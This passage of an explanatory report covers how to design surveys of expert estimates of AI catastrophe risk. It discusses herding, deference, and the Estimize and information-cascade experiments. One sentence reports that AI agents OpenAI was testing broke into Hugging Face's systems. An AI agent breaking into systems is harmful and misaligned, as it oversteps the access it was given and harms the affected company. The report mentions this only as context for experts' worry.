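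Each release had a page with the company's past earnings, the Wall Street average, the current Estimize average and every Estimize forecast so far. The site logged page views, so Da and Huang could tell which users had looked at the page for more than five seconds before forecasting. In a typical release, these users made about 36% of the forecasts.

Users who looked were more accurate. Their forecasts missed by 0.7 cents less than other forecasts of the same earnings, or 0.3 cents less once Da and Huang allowed for differences between users. But the average forecast was less accurate when more users had looked. Da and Huang estimate that it would miss by 3.8 cents more if everyone looked than if nobody did, a large difference given that the median miss was 3 cents. Part of this difference may arise because users look more often when a company is hard to forecast. When Da and Huang measured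 the Estimize error relative to Wall Street's error on the same release, their estimate implied a difference of only about 0.8 cents.

They also compared the average of forecasts made after looking with the average of those made without looking, within each release. The average of forecasts made without looking was closer to the truth in 59% of releases, even though the individual forecasts made after looking had the lower mean squared error in 54%. Looking made forecasts less diverse, which outweighed the gain in individual accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the users who didn't look, because they usually supplied more of the forecasts, and averaging more forecasts cancels more error.

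Users who looked at the page gave less weight to their own information. On average, Estimize users relied on their own information more than a statistically ideal forecaster would, and looking at the page removed about two thirds of the excess. Their individual forecasts improved, but the average included less of what they knew. Da and Huang conclude that overconfident users can make the average more accurate, because they keep contributing their own information even when following the crowd would improve their individual forecasts.

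#### Hiding the forecasts at random

Whether looking caused these differences could not be established from the records alone, since users with little information of their own may have been the most likely to look. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. They chose companies at random and randomly assigned some users to see a blind version of a chosen company's page when they first opened it. The blind version hid the Estimize average and all individual forecasts for the coming release but still showed the Wall Street average. After a user submitted a blind forecast, the site restored the full page and the user could revise the forecast.

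Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the forecast closest in time by a user who could see the full page, so both averages for a release contained the same number of forecasts. They dropped any pair whose forecasts were more than 24 hours apart, which left 103 releases with at least 15 pairs each. The two groups of users were also similar. In each group, 27% were financial professionals, and past forecasts had missed by about 11 cents on average.

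Individual blind forecasts were less accurate by about 0.2 cents, but their average was closer to the truth in 62 of the 103 releases. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.0001 that so large a majority would arise by chance. That seems too low, because a fair coin would land heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2% of the time. The result still favours blind forecasting, although the blind average was further from the truth in the other 41 releases.

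The pilot for the experiment covered 13 companies and let users revise their blind forecasts. About half of the blind users revised within ten minutes, so little new information could have arrived in between. Da and Huang compared the average blind forecast with the average after revision, using the original forecasts of users who made no changes. The blind average was more accurate for ten companies and the revised average for two, with one tie. But the individual forecasts were more accurate after revision for ten of the 13 companies.

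The blind average's advantage was smaller than the score of ten to two suggests. For Apple, with 133 forecasters, the blind average missed by 7.44 cents and the revised average by 7.45. The blind average's ten wins add up to 3.2 cents. Its two losses add up to the same amount, most of it from the drug company Gilead. Over the 13 companies, both averages missed by 22.9 cents. The pilot is therefore good evidence that revision usually made the average forecast slightly worse, but no evidence that it increased the average size of the error across companies.

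The results convinced Estimize to change its design. Since November 2015, it has hidden other users' forecasts from each user until they submit their own. It told users that their own estimates might be less accurate than the average of their peers but would help to build a better consensus. For the same set of companies, the Estimize average beat Wall Street's on 56.7% of releases before the experiments and 64.1% after the switch. Comparing the two averages accounts for changes that made all earnings easier or harder to forecast, but other changes on the site may have contributed. On releases with more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was smaller, from 62.4% to 66.7%, and could have been due to chance.

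#### Following influential users

Da and Huang also asked whose forecasts influenced other users. They measured influence with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A user scores highly if many others, especially influential ones, view their forecasts, much as in Golub and Jackson's model. Three simpler measures gave similar results. Users who viewed a page with many forecasts by influential users gave even less weight to their own information than viewers of other pages did. When influential users forecast above the current average early on, the average usually rose later.

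Users had more influence, as measured by PageRank, if they made more forecasts and if others viewed them more often, but their past accuracy made no difference. Da and Huang write in their introduction that influential users were not more accurate, although a later passage claims that they were. Their analysis of errors does not depend on which is right. They used movements in a company's share price as a rough check on the direction of the news. When the price was falling, the final average became less accurate if influential users raised their forecasts and more accurate if they lowered them, so followers passed on good information as well as mistakes.

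### Why the average gains in some groups and loses in others

In all these experiments, a typical person who saw other answers could improve by moving towards them. Someone who will act on their own estimate should therefore look at other people's answers, but an organiser who wants the most accurate average benefits from sharing answers only if the gain in individual accuracy exceeds the loss of diversity. The gain was larger than the loss in the evenly connected groups studied by Becker and colleagues, but usually not on Estimize.

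One likely reason is the value of each person's private information. A student guessing the number of sweets in a jar sees the same photograph as everyone else, so has little private information to lose. An Estimize user who works for a supplier may know something about a company's sales that no other user does, and if that user copies the current average, that information never enters the average. Order also matters. In the laboratory experiments, everyone wrote down an answer before seeing any others. Many Estimize users looked at other forecasts before making their first, so errors in early forecasts could carry over into later ones.

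Suppose ten experts answer 20% to a question about AI and an eleventh, who has seen unpublished test results, thinks 60%. If she answers without seeing the others, the mean is 23.6%. If she sees their answers first and moves halfway towards them, she answers 40% and the mean is 21.8%. The median is 20% either way, so an organiser who publishes only the median leaves out her evidence. But a careful organiser who saw one answer of 60% among ten of 20% would ask her what she knows, and would be more likely to overlook an answer of 40%.

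The result also depends on whose answers people see, because a prominent person's mistake can spread to the whole group. If an organiser decides to show experts any answers, a summary of the panel's answers is safer than its most famous member's answer, and a median is safer than a mean when some answers are extreme.

### Applying the results to AI risk

Laboratory groups improved partly because people with poor answers revised them more, which requires people to sense when they are wrong. AI experts may lack that sense. Students know roughly whether they have any idea how tall a building is, but researchers estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe have never learned how such estimates turned out, so the most stubborn of them need not be the most accurate. If stubbornness is unrelated to accuracy, exchanging numbers on equal terms brings the answers closer together without improving the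 mean, and it makes the mean worse if the most confident experts are also the most mistaken.

Estimize is closer to an expert survey in several ways. Its users forecast the future, many had professional knowledge, and they could consult a well-known public consensus. Even the blind users in the experiment saw the Wall Street average. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of hiding a panel's answers from people who already knew a public estimate, and an AI survey can hide answers in the same way. The benefit might be much larger if nobody had seen a public estimate, but the experiment did not test that.

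Forecasting earnings also differs greatly from estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Earnings forecasters see the result within weeks and can learn from it every quarter, and Estimize rewarded them for accuracy. Experts who estimate the probability of catastrophe are mostly concerned with their reputations, and an unusual answer may hurt those more than a wrong one. That would make them more likely than Estimize users to follow the panel, but none of these experiments tested this or asked for the probability of an event that would happen once or never. The Estimize results are a better guide for shorter-range questions, such as next year's benchmark scores or AI companies' revenue.

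Showing experts each other's answers had mostly modest measured effects on the average answer, and hiding answers does not correct errors that experts bring with them. The stronger reason for hiding answers at first is that once experts have seen them, the organiser can never find out what they would have said otherwise. An organiser who first records sealed answers, each given before the expert sees any other panel member's, can still show the panel's answers later and keep both sets.

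This precaution does little harm, because an expert who answers alone may give a somewhat worse estimate but can correct it after seeing the others. The organiser should not treat closer agreement or greater confidence as proof that the revised answers are better, because in Zurich both increased while the average hardly improved. With earnings, the company's report shows which average was closer. Most questions about AI catastrophe will have no such report, so the sealed answers may be the only evidence of how much of the final agreement existed before the experts saw each other's numbers.

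## Finding out what AI experts have read and asking for their own view

Sealing a panel's answers stops experts from seeing what the others said, but they may already have read dozens of other people's estimates. AI researchers give probabilities of catastrophe in interviews and posts, sign joint letters and comment on each other's figures. An organiser cannot undo this reading, but can ask experts what they have read, ask for a judgement that leaves out other people's opinions, and recruit experts who have not all read the same things.

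### How public positions reach experts

The most direct route is a published number. Many well-known people have stated their "p(doom)", researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements from eleven prominent researchers and executives. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, said about 20%, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said more than 80%. The site includes a complaint that many people in Silicon Valley trade such numbers "a bit like baseball cards".

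Some experts gave their probability of doom just after hearing someone else's. When an interviewer guessed 10% to 90%, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, replied that he would probably give the same range. He may well have held that view already, but we can't tell from the exchange. Other experts also judge colleagues whose estimates differ from theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the probability at 70% and called people who put it below about 20% very unreasonable. That gives a colleague who privately thinks 5% a reason to keep quiet or to answer 20%.

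Joint statements usually contain no probability. In May 2023, hundreds of experts and public figures signed a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All eleven people in the collection signed it, including Hendrycks and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Legg had said in 2011 that the probability was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". A signature is therefore weak evidence of the signer's estimate, though other researchers can see from a long list of eminent names that they can worry about extinction without looking foolish.

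A second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed it, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, from the Greek news site Insider.gr, names two co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signers. Many employees of those companies must have known where their most senior colleagues stood before deciding whether to sign, so the signatures shouldn't be counted as 1,300 separate judgements.

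People who answer surveys also hear the results of earlier ones. The collection of expert statements opens with a 2022 survey in which 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. On the blog of AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, a reader mentions an "argument from expert opinion" that cites a 5% risk. If a researcher hears that argument and then answers the next survey, the field's old average influences the new one. Agreement between two surveys a few years apart is then weaker evidence than it seems.

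Forecasts from AI companies can shape estimates of risk without mentioning risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), the prominent safety researcher Paul Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, but his own estimate ranges from several months to several years. Few experts state so explicitly which forecast they read and how far their own differs from it.

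Besides reading the same published forecasts, colleagues see the same internal results and hear the same arguments, and they often take both with them when they change jobs. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Christiano led alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at OpenAI until 2021. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, senior staff may have seen more private evidence, which would be a reason to trust them more. They may also have spent longer among worried colleagues, or have joined because they were worried, and one employee's impression isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

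#### AI assistants

AI assistants are the newest route by which experts encounter each other's views, and there is little evidence about their effect. Two researchers who ask the same chatbot how likely an AI catastrophe is will probably get the same few well-known estimates and similar arguments. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much, because the companies train their models on much of the same public text.

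*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer for the news site Axios, contains one small trace of this route. It links to a CNN transcript in which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discusses his estimate, and the link ends with a tag that ChatGPT adds to the links it supplies. Someone working on the article apparently found the transcript through ChatGPT, and the article then passed Hinton's 10–20% on to its readers. This example involves a journalist, so it is no evidence of how often experts consult an assistant before they answer a survey.

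As an easy precaution, the organiser can put the survey's questions to the most popular AI assistants several times before the survey opens, and keep the answers. If many experts later give the same number for the same reasons as one of the assistants, the organiser can ask them whether they consulted it.

### Three estimates in two days

In September 2026, experts' views were spreading through several of these routes at once. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he added that senior researchers who choose careful words for the press express fear in private. Coxon gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied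 that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

Few AI researchers can have missed Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* reports more than 125 million views for the post, and *Anthropic-chefen*, on the Swedish site Dagens PS, reports over ten million for the reply.

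On 9 September, the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton if he, too, put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10%. He said that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). He also said that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). Derbyshire had put the 10% figure in her question, and Hinton might have given the same answer if she had asked about 5% or 20% instead. A survey question should therefore never contain a number.

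Christiano published his statement the same day. He put the "all-things-considered" risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not mention Coxon or Hubinger, and he had a separate reason to write, because OpenAI had just announced his appointment to its nonprofit's board. The next morning, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) nevertheless presented him as one of several pioneers backing the warning.

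The three estimates are not of the same thing, though a hurried reader could take them as agreement on roughly 10%. Loss of control could leave many people alive, and Christiano's periods are much shorter than a decade. If the risk continued at the average rate implied by his 15% over three years, it would reach about 42% in ten. Press coverage blurred the differences further. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Anthropic researchers' estimate as more than 10% "this decade", which shortens Hubinger's ten years to about four. An expert who read about the exchange that week may remember the number but not the event or period it referred to.

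The episode shows that a researcher who answered a survey in mid-September had probably just seen a figure near 10%, but not that anyone's answer changed. The experts were also responding to the same events. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Coxon named that attack in his post, Christiano referred to recent incidents, and Hinton discussed the attack in an interview the following month. If the attack made all three more worried, their estimates would have risen together even if none had read the others.

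Dates can help to separate the two explanations. The attack had been public since July, so a sudden rise in a survey's answers between 7 and 12 September would suggest that the posts caused it. Some of that rise might still be reasonable, because Coxon and Hubinger worked inside a leading company and an expert could infer from their alarm that they had seen something worrying. Organisers can make this comparison only if they record the date of every answer.

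### Hinton's two figures

Hinton has given the clearest example of an expert whose published number differs from his own conclusion. It comes from a question-and-answer session that METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published on YouTube in June 2024. About 38 minutes in, Hinton says he actually thinks the risk of the existential threat is more than 50%. He adds, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He says a plausible figure that takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows is 10 to 20%.

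Hinton's own view, based on the evidence and arguments before he gives weight to others' disagreement, is more than 50%. His all-things-considered view, which includes that weight, is 10–20%. The collection on the If Anyone Builds It website quotes only the figure above 50%, while Scribner gives only 10–20%. Two researchers who each read one of these pages could come away with opposite ideas of whether Hinton thinks catastrophe is likely.

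The lower figure, which newspapers attribute to Hinton, probably reflects his acquaintances' opinions more than his own. Suppose his own view is exactly 50%, the people he knows average 10%, and he settles on 15%. His own view then gets one eighth of the weight. If they average 5%, it gets a little over a fifth. These weights are rough, since Hinton presumably used no formula and gave a lower bound and a range rather than exact values.

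Hinton has also explained the number in other ways. TechSpot quotes him as saying he happens to agree with Elon Musk on a 10 to 20% chance that AI will take over, "but that's just a wild guess". In an October 2026 *Guardian* interview, he answered criticism from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Hinton said he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the figure to a warning that a car has a 10% chance of overturning, which would keep anyone from getting in.

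A published probability can be an expert's own view, their all-things-considered view or a way to convey a warning, and readers often cannot tell which. If Coxon is right that senior researchers moderate their language for the press, some published figures may also be lower than what the researchers believe. An organiser should therefore not fill gaps in a panel with the missing experts' public statements.

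The distinction is older than the argument about AI and, according to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, seems to go back to a 2008 comment by Rolf Nelson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Nelson regretted that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in the opinions of others. Hal Finney then wrote a post there on why the concept matters. In the usual version, a person's own view may draw on other people's reasons but not on the mere fact that they believe something.

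An expert's own view can therefore still be influenced by other people. Hinton's figure above 50%, for example, may rest largely on arguments he heard from others. Asking experts for their own views removes deference to others' opinions, but their answers will still be correlated because they share evidence and reasoning.

### What deference does to the average

Suppose five experts' own views are 50%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, with a mean of 16%. They learn this mean, and each reports a figure halfway between it and their own view. The reported answers are 33%, 13%, 13%, 10.5% and 10.5%. Their mean is still 16%, but the standard deviation has fallen from 17.1 points to 8.6. Someone who saw only the reported answers would think the experts agreed far more than they do, and a standard error calculated from those answers would be half as large as one calculated from the experts' own views. The median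 has also risen from 10% to 13%, so deference changes the result of a survey that publishes medians, even when every expert defers to the same degree.

The mean stays the same only because everyone defers equally. If only the expert at 50% moves halfway to the average, the mean falls to 12.6%, and if only the other four do, it rises to 19.4%. Whoever defers least gets the most weight, whether or not that person knows the most. An expert like Hinton, whose own view is high but who is willing to defer, makes the average lower than it would be in a survey of experts' own views.

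The mean also moves when everyone shifts towards a figure from outside the panel. Suppose all five experts have read the same one of Hinton's two figures, simplified here to 15% and 50%, and each moves halfway towards it. The table compares the results.

| What the experts report | Answers (%) | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own views | 50, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 16 | 10 | 17.1 |
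| Everyone halfway to the panel's mean, 16% | 33, 13, 13, 10.5, 10.5 | 16 | 13 | 8.6 |
| Only the highest expert halfway to the panel's mean | 33, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 12.6 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Everyone halfway to a famous 15% | 32.5, 12.5, 12.5, 10, 10 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 8.6 |
| Everyone halfway to a famous 50% | 50, 30, 30, 27.5, 27.5 | 33 | 30 | 8.6 |

The same five people with the same evidence would give answers averaging 15.5% or 33%, depending on which of Hinton's figures they had seen. The standard deviation is 8.6 points either way, the same as when they defer to each other, so no one could tell from the spread of the answers which figure they had followed.

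Deference can also cause an opinion to be counted twice. Suppose four of Hinton's acquaintances think the risk is about 10%, and he lowers his public figure to 15% partly because of them. They then read his figure and take it as confirmation from an eminent scientist that their estimates are about right. But his figure largely reflects their own opinion and hides most of his disagreement with them. If all five take part in a survey, their answers will show a consensus between 10% and 15%.

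An organiser who knew how far each expert had moved could work backwards to the expert's own view. If an expert reports 33% after moving halfway towards an average of 16%, their own view must be 50%. But the result depends heavily on the weight the expert is assumed to have given the average. At a weight of 40%, their own view would be about 44%, and at 60% it would be 58.5%. Experts seldom know these weights, so it is better to ask for their own view directly.

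### The dispute over deference

Defenders of epistemic modesty, such as Gregory Lewis in a 2017 essay, think experts are right to defer. They argue that someone who disagrees with equally well-informed people has no special reason to think the others are mistaken, and so should move towards their view. This is a strong argument for a person who has to act on an estimate. In the earlier example of the well-known leader, an individual expert did best by moving 80% of the way to the leader's figure. Hinton reasoned similarly in 2024.

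Critics reply that deferring can make people act worse. One participant in *Ingroup deference*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that all-things-considered probabilities, which factor in other people's views, are "right" and people's own probabilities are "wrong". The participant says that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions. One reason critics give is that if all researchers plan around the same blended estimate, they may all prepare for the most likely scenario and neglect the others. People also understand their own view in more detail, so a researcher who acts on a borrowed conclusion may later find that its author had quite different actions in mind.

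The forum participant was replying to someone who accepted that acting on unlikely scenarios can open up neglected opportunities but doubted that anyone should want to get the probabilities wrong. That doubt seems justified. A researcher can consistently give a scenario a 5% chance and still think it deserves a career's work because hardly anyone else is preparing for it. It is harder to say whether particular people defer too much, because that depends on whether the group they defer to is correct.

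A survey organiser can ask experts for their own views without deciding how much experts should defer to each other in general. Averaging those views counts each expert's opinion once, with weights the organiser has chosen. If the experts have already deferred to each other, their opinions are counted again, with weights that nobody knows. Even someone who fully accepts epistemic modesty can want the panel's own views, because a modest reader needs to know what the others concluded before deferring.

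There is also a good argument for collecting all-things-considered views. Experts often know which of their colleagues are reliable, and the organiser usually does not. If three respondents move towards a fourth's answer because they know she ran the most relevant experiment, a plain average of own views leaves that information out. A specialist in computer vision who has never thought about extinction may also have an own view that is little better than a guess, and may be wise to trust someone else. But neither point justifies collecting only all-things-considered views, because the organiser could not then tell whether respondents had deferred to reliable colleagues or to famous ones.

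### Wording that asks for both views

A question that just asks for "your probability" leaves each expert to choose between the two views. Hinton could honestly answer either 15% or 55%. The following wording asks for each in turn:

> 1. What is the probability that AI will cause the death of every human being before the end of 2036? Please answer from the evidence and arguments you know, including arguments you learned from other people, but give no weight to the fact that particular people hold an opinion or have published a number.
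>
> 2. Now answer again, giving other people's opinions as much weight as you think they deserve. Your two answers may be the same.
>
> 3. If your answers differ, whose opinions made the difference?
>
> 4. Is either answer different from what you would say in public? If so, what would you say in public?

Experts give their own view first so that they do not have to start from a blended figure and try to subtract other people's views from it. The organiser tells them that the answers may be the same because some people would otherwise invent a difference to satisfy the organiser. The question about public statements lets experts in Hinton's position report a number that they use mainly as a warning. Experts will answer that question candidly only if they trust the organiser to keep their answers confidential.

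Alarm among insiders is hard to assign to either question. An expert may reason that people at AI companies have seen unreleased systems and are frightened, so the systems must be dangerous. By the strict definition, the insiders' fear is an opinion and belongs in the second answer, while anything specific they have revealed about the systems belongs in the first. An example in the instructions would help, because otherwise some experts will include the same alarm in the first answer and others in the second.

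Breaking a well-known question into parts can also help. Many experts have read somebody's probability of extinction, but far fewer have read one for each step towards it. Bengio's 20% rested on several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. If a survey asks about the steps separately, an expert who has adopted Bengio's total has to work out whether the parts support it. The organiser can also see whether experts who agree on the total disagree about the steps. The method works less well when there is already a well-known estimate for one of the steps, such as OpenAI's 18-month forecast.

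### Questions about what experts have read

Questions about exposure should come after the estimates, since asking whether an expert recalls any published probability is an excellent way to bring one to mind. The organiser can ask:

> 1. Before this survey, whose estimates of this risk, or a similar one, had you seen or heard? Please include surveys and forecasts by organisations.
>
> 2. If you recall a number, please write it down from memory, with the event and period it covered and roughly when you saw it.
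>
> 3. Had you formed your own estimate before you first saw one of these?
>
> 4. Which public statements about AI risk have you signed, if any?
>
> 5. Where have you worked or studied in the past ten years, and with whom do you most often discuss this subject?
>
> 6. Have you asked an AI assistant about this question, today or earlier? If so, which assistant, and did it give you a number?

An open question about names should come before any list, because people will tick a famous name they had not thought of until they saw it. A short list afterwards can still catch estimates the expert recognises but did not recall. Asking what event and period each estimate covered shows whether the expert remembers it correctly. In September, Christiano gave a 4% risk of losing control within a year. In November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*,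 he said there was maybe a 20% chance that, within a year, AI misalignment would stop people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. An expert who remembers only the 20% figure may mistake it for an estimate of extinction.

These answers show what experts have read, but not how it affected their estimates. Someone who read that the risk was 10% and then answered 10% may have copied the figure, or may have reached it years earlier. Experts who recall a number probably also follow the subject more closely than those who don't, and people who already worry about AI may read more about it. Grouping the answers by what people had read is a useful start, and the organiser can also ask experts to predict what others will answer.

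#### What experts cannot report

Experts told to give no weight to published opinions can only guess what they would have concluded without reading them. Someone who saw Hubinger's figure may sincerely but wrongly believe that it had no effect. Someone else may overcorrect, moving from 10% to 25% to show independence. People also forget where a number came from, so a figure they first came across in an interview years ago can feel like their own conclusion.

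Asking experts for their views early works better than asking them later to remember what they thought. If a standing panel answered in August 2026, its organiser has a record of what members thought before Coxon resigned. Even carefully worded questions could not recover those views in October. New members should give their own views when they join, before they receive any background reading. For the same reason, a survey invitation should not quote the previous survey's results.

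### Recruiting experts with different sources

Experts cannot remove influences they have already absorbed, so the choice of whom to invite matters more than the wording of any question. The formula for the effective number of experts can show how much this choice matters. Suppose the errors of two experts have a correlation of 0.5 if they share an employer and 0.1 if they don't. These values are guesses, but using them to compare panels is still instructive.

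| Panel | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|
| 40 people from one employer | 2.0 |
| 40 people from four employers, ten from each | 4.7 |
| 400 people from four employers, 100 from each | 5.0 |
| 40 people from 40 employers | 8.2 |

Inviting ten times as many people from the same four employers adds almost nothing to the effective number of independent judgements, while spreading 40 invitations over 40 employers nearly doubles it. The organiser can limit how many people come from any one company or research group and give the remaining places to people from elsewhere.

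Current job titles are a poor guide to how independent two experts are of each other. Coxon would have counted as an Anthropic employee in early September, but he had previously worked at OpenAI. Christiano joined OpenAI's board from outside but had earlier led a team there. Chivers notes that Christiano also wrote an influential paper in 2016 with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. An organiser should also look at past employers, supervisors and co-authors.

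Employers may also affect experts' answers through money and reputation, and the direction is not obvious. According to Dagens PS, the computer scientist Wendy Hall suspects that some of the September warnings were publicity ahead of stock-market listings. Coxon, by contrast, claims that senior people play down their fears in public. Organisers don't need to know which of them is right if their panel includes academics, government evaluators and people who have left the industry.

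Specialists in computer security know how attackers get past defences, biologists know what it takes to make a pathogen, and economists have studied how quickly firms adopt new technology. These experts may know too little about AI to answer the headline question well, but each can judge one of the steps towards an answer. An organiser can ask everyone the headline question and ask the specialists more detailed questions about their own subjects.

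The organiser can keep newcomers from looking up a famous estimate by giving them a neutral description of the question and the main evidence, without probabilities, and enough time to form a view. Experts who disagree about the risk should write that description together, because a one-sided briefing could also lead the newcomers to make the same error.

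## Collecting the answers: anonymously, at the same time or in turn

The organiser has to decide whether experts can see earlier answers, whether answers carry names, and whether experts answer at the same time or in turn. These are separate choices, though words such as "anonymous" and "sequential" tend to merge them. Whether experts can see earlier answers matters most for independence, because an expert cannot follow an answer they have not seen.

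Collecting answers in turn preserves independence only if earlier answers stay hidden. Suppose 60 experts fill in an online survey over three weeks. If nobody sees any results until it closes, the last expert to reply knows no more about the panel's views than the first did. But if the survey page shows a running median, the last expert has seen a summary of the other 59 answers, with or without names. Voting at the same moment is mainly a way to hide answers among people in the same room.

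The table compares several procedures, including two used by the committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Procedure | Experts see earlier answers | Answers carry names | Answers arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts state probabilities in public | Yes | Yes | No |
| FDA committees before August 2007 | Yes | Yes | No |
| FDA committees since August 2007 | No | Yes | Yes |
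| Online survey with a running median | Yes, in summary | No | No |
| Sealed online survey | No | To the organiser only | No |

### How a cascade starts

Abhijit Banerjee (1992) and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) explained why visible answers can mislead even a panel of perfectly rational people. In what economists call an information cascade, people who have seen earlier choices rationally follow them and ignore their own private evidence.

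Suppose experts say in turn whether a new AI system has a dangerous capability. Before anyone tests it, yes and no are equally likely. Each expert has run a private test that gives the right result two times in three, and the tests' errors are independent. The experts hear each other's answers but not each other's test results.

The first expert's test is positive, so she thinks yes is 67% likely to be correct and says yes. Everyone can infer her result from her answer. If the second expert's test is also positive, he says yes too. If it is negative, the two results cancel out and he is left at 50%. We assume that experts in this position go with their own test, so he says no. Everyone can therefore infer from a second yes that the second test was positive.

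The third expert has heard two yeses, but her own test is negative. A positive result doubles the odds of a yes and a negative result halves them, so the odds are 2 × 2 ÷ 2, or two to one. A yes is still 67% likely, and she should say yes against her own evidence. With a positive test she would have said yes as well, at odds of eight to one. Her answer is the same whatever her test showed, so it gives the fourth expert no new information. The fourth expert is in exactly the position she was in, and so is everyone after that. (The third expert should follow two yeses even if undecided experts toss a coin instead, although a yes is then only 56% likely.)

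A long line of such experts settles on the wrong answer about 20% of the time. The first two tests are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, the third expert starts again as if nobody had spoken, so a cascade is four times as likely to be right as wrong. If 101 of the same experts gave sealed answers, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Experts in a cascade run just as many tests, but nearly all the results stay private. Anyone reading their answers would see almost complete agreement whether the cascade was right or wrong.

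AI risk surveys usually ask for probabilities, which reveal more than a yes or a no. In the example, the third expert would answer 67% after a negative test and 89% after a positive one, so the fourth could work out the third's result. The strict cascade disappears, but the average is still distorted. Suppose four tests come out positive, positive, negative and negative, and each expert correctly combines their own result with what they can infer from earlier answers. They answer 67%, 80%, 67% and 50%. The last answer is right, because the evidence is evenly balanced, but the mean is 66%. If the two negative tests had come first, the answers would have been 33%, 20%, 33% and 50%, with a mean of 34%.

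When experts see earlier answers before giving their own, early evidence influences every later one, so the average counts that evidence several times. Sealed answers based on the same four tests would be 67%, 67%, 33% and 33%, and their mean would be 50% whatever order the tests came in.

### What people do when they answer in turn

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with balls drawn from urns. Participants took turns predicting which of two urns the balls came from, and earned money if they were right. Before predicting, each saw a private draw and heard the earlier predictions. When the first predictions agreed strongly enough to make following them rational, later participants usually followed them, even when their own draw suggested the other urn.

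Later experimenters doubted that participants had reasoned the way the theory assumes. In their own version of the experiment, Huck and Oechssler (1999), *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than rational updating did. In a larger repeat with 227 people, Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, found that fewer than 10% could carry out the whole inference, from working out what earlier participants had seen to applying Bayes's theorem.

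People who stick with their own evidence help a panel because their answers still reflect that evidence, as with the overconfident users of Estimize. But people who can't work out what evidence lies behind others' answers can also make worse mistakes than a rational person would. Someone who hears ten yeses and treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too certain, because eight of the ten may have copied the first two.

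Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, measured how seeing earlier answers affects whether the majority is right. Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two options each, such as which of two shapes was larger or whether Germany invaded Denmark in 1939 or 1940. People either saw how often earlier participants had chosen each option or saw no earlier choices. Frey and van de Rijt focused on the 25 questions that most people got right when answering independently. On these, the majority was right in 160 of 200 cases when earlier choices were visible and in 179 of 200 when they were hidden. Seeing earlier choices made individual answers more accurate, but it did not produce more correct majorities in any of the eight sessions.

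They also ran an online experiment with groups of up to 100. EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a news item from van de Rijt's university, summarises it. On easy questions, later participants eventually corrected early mistakes. On difficult ones, a group that started with a wrong majority still had one after a hundred answers. A larger panel therefore doesn't protect against early mistakes on hard questions, even though those are the questions for which organisers most want a large panel.

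The effect can reverse on questions that most people get wrong on their own. In the groups of 100, Frey and van de Rijt found that letting people see earlier choices raised the share of correct majorities on such questions from 9% to 30%. Independent answers to these questions almost always produce a wrong majority, but if several early answers happen to be correct, they can lead later respondents to choose correctly too. The experiment included few such questions, and the smaller online groups showed no improvement. To use this effect deliberately, an organiser would have to know that most of the panel was wrong, and would then not need the survey.

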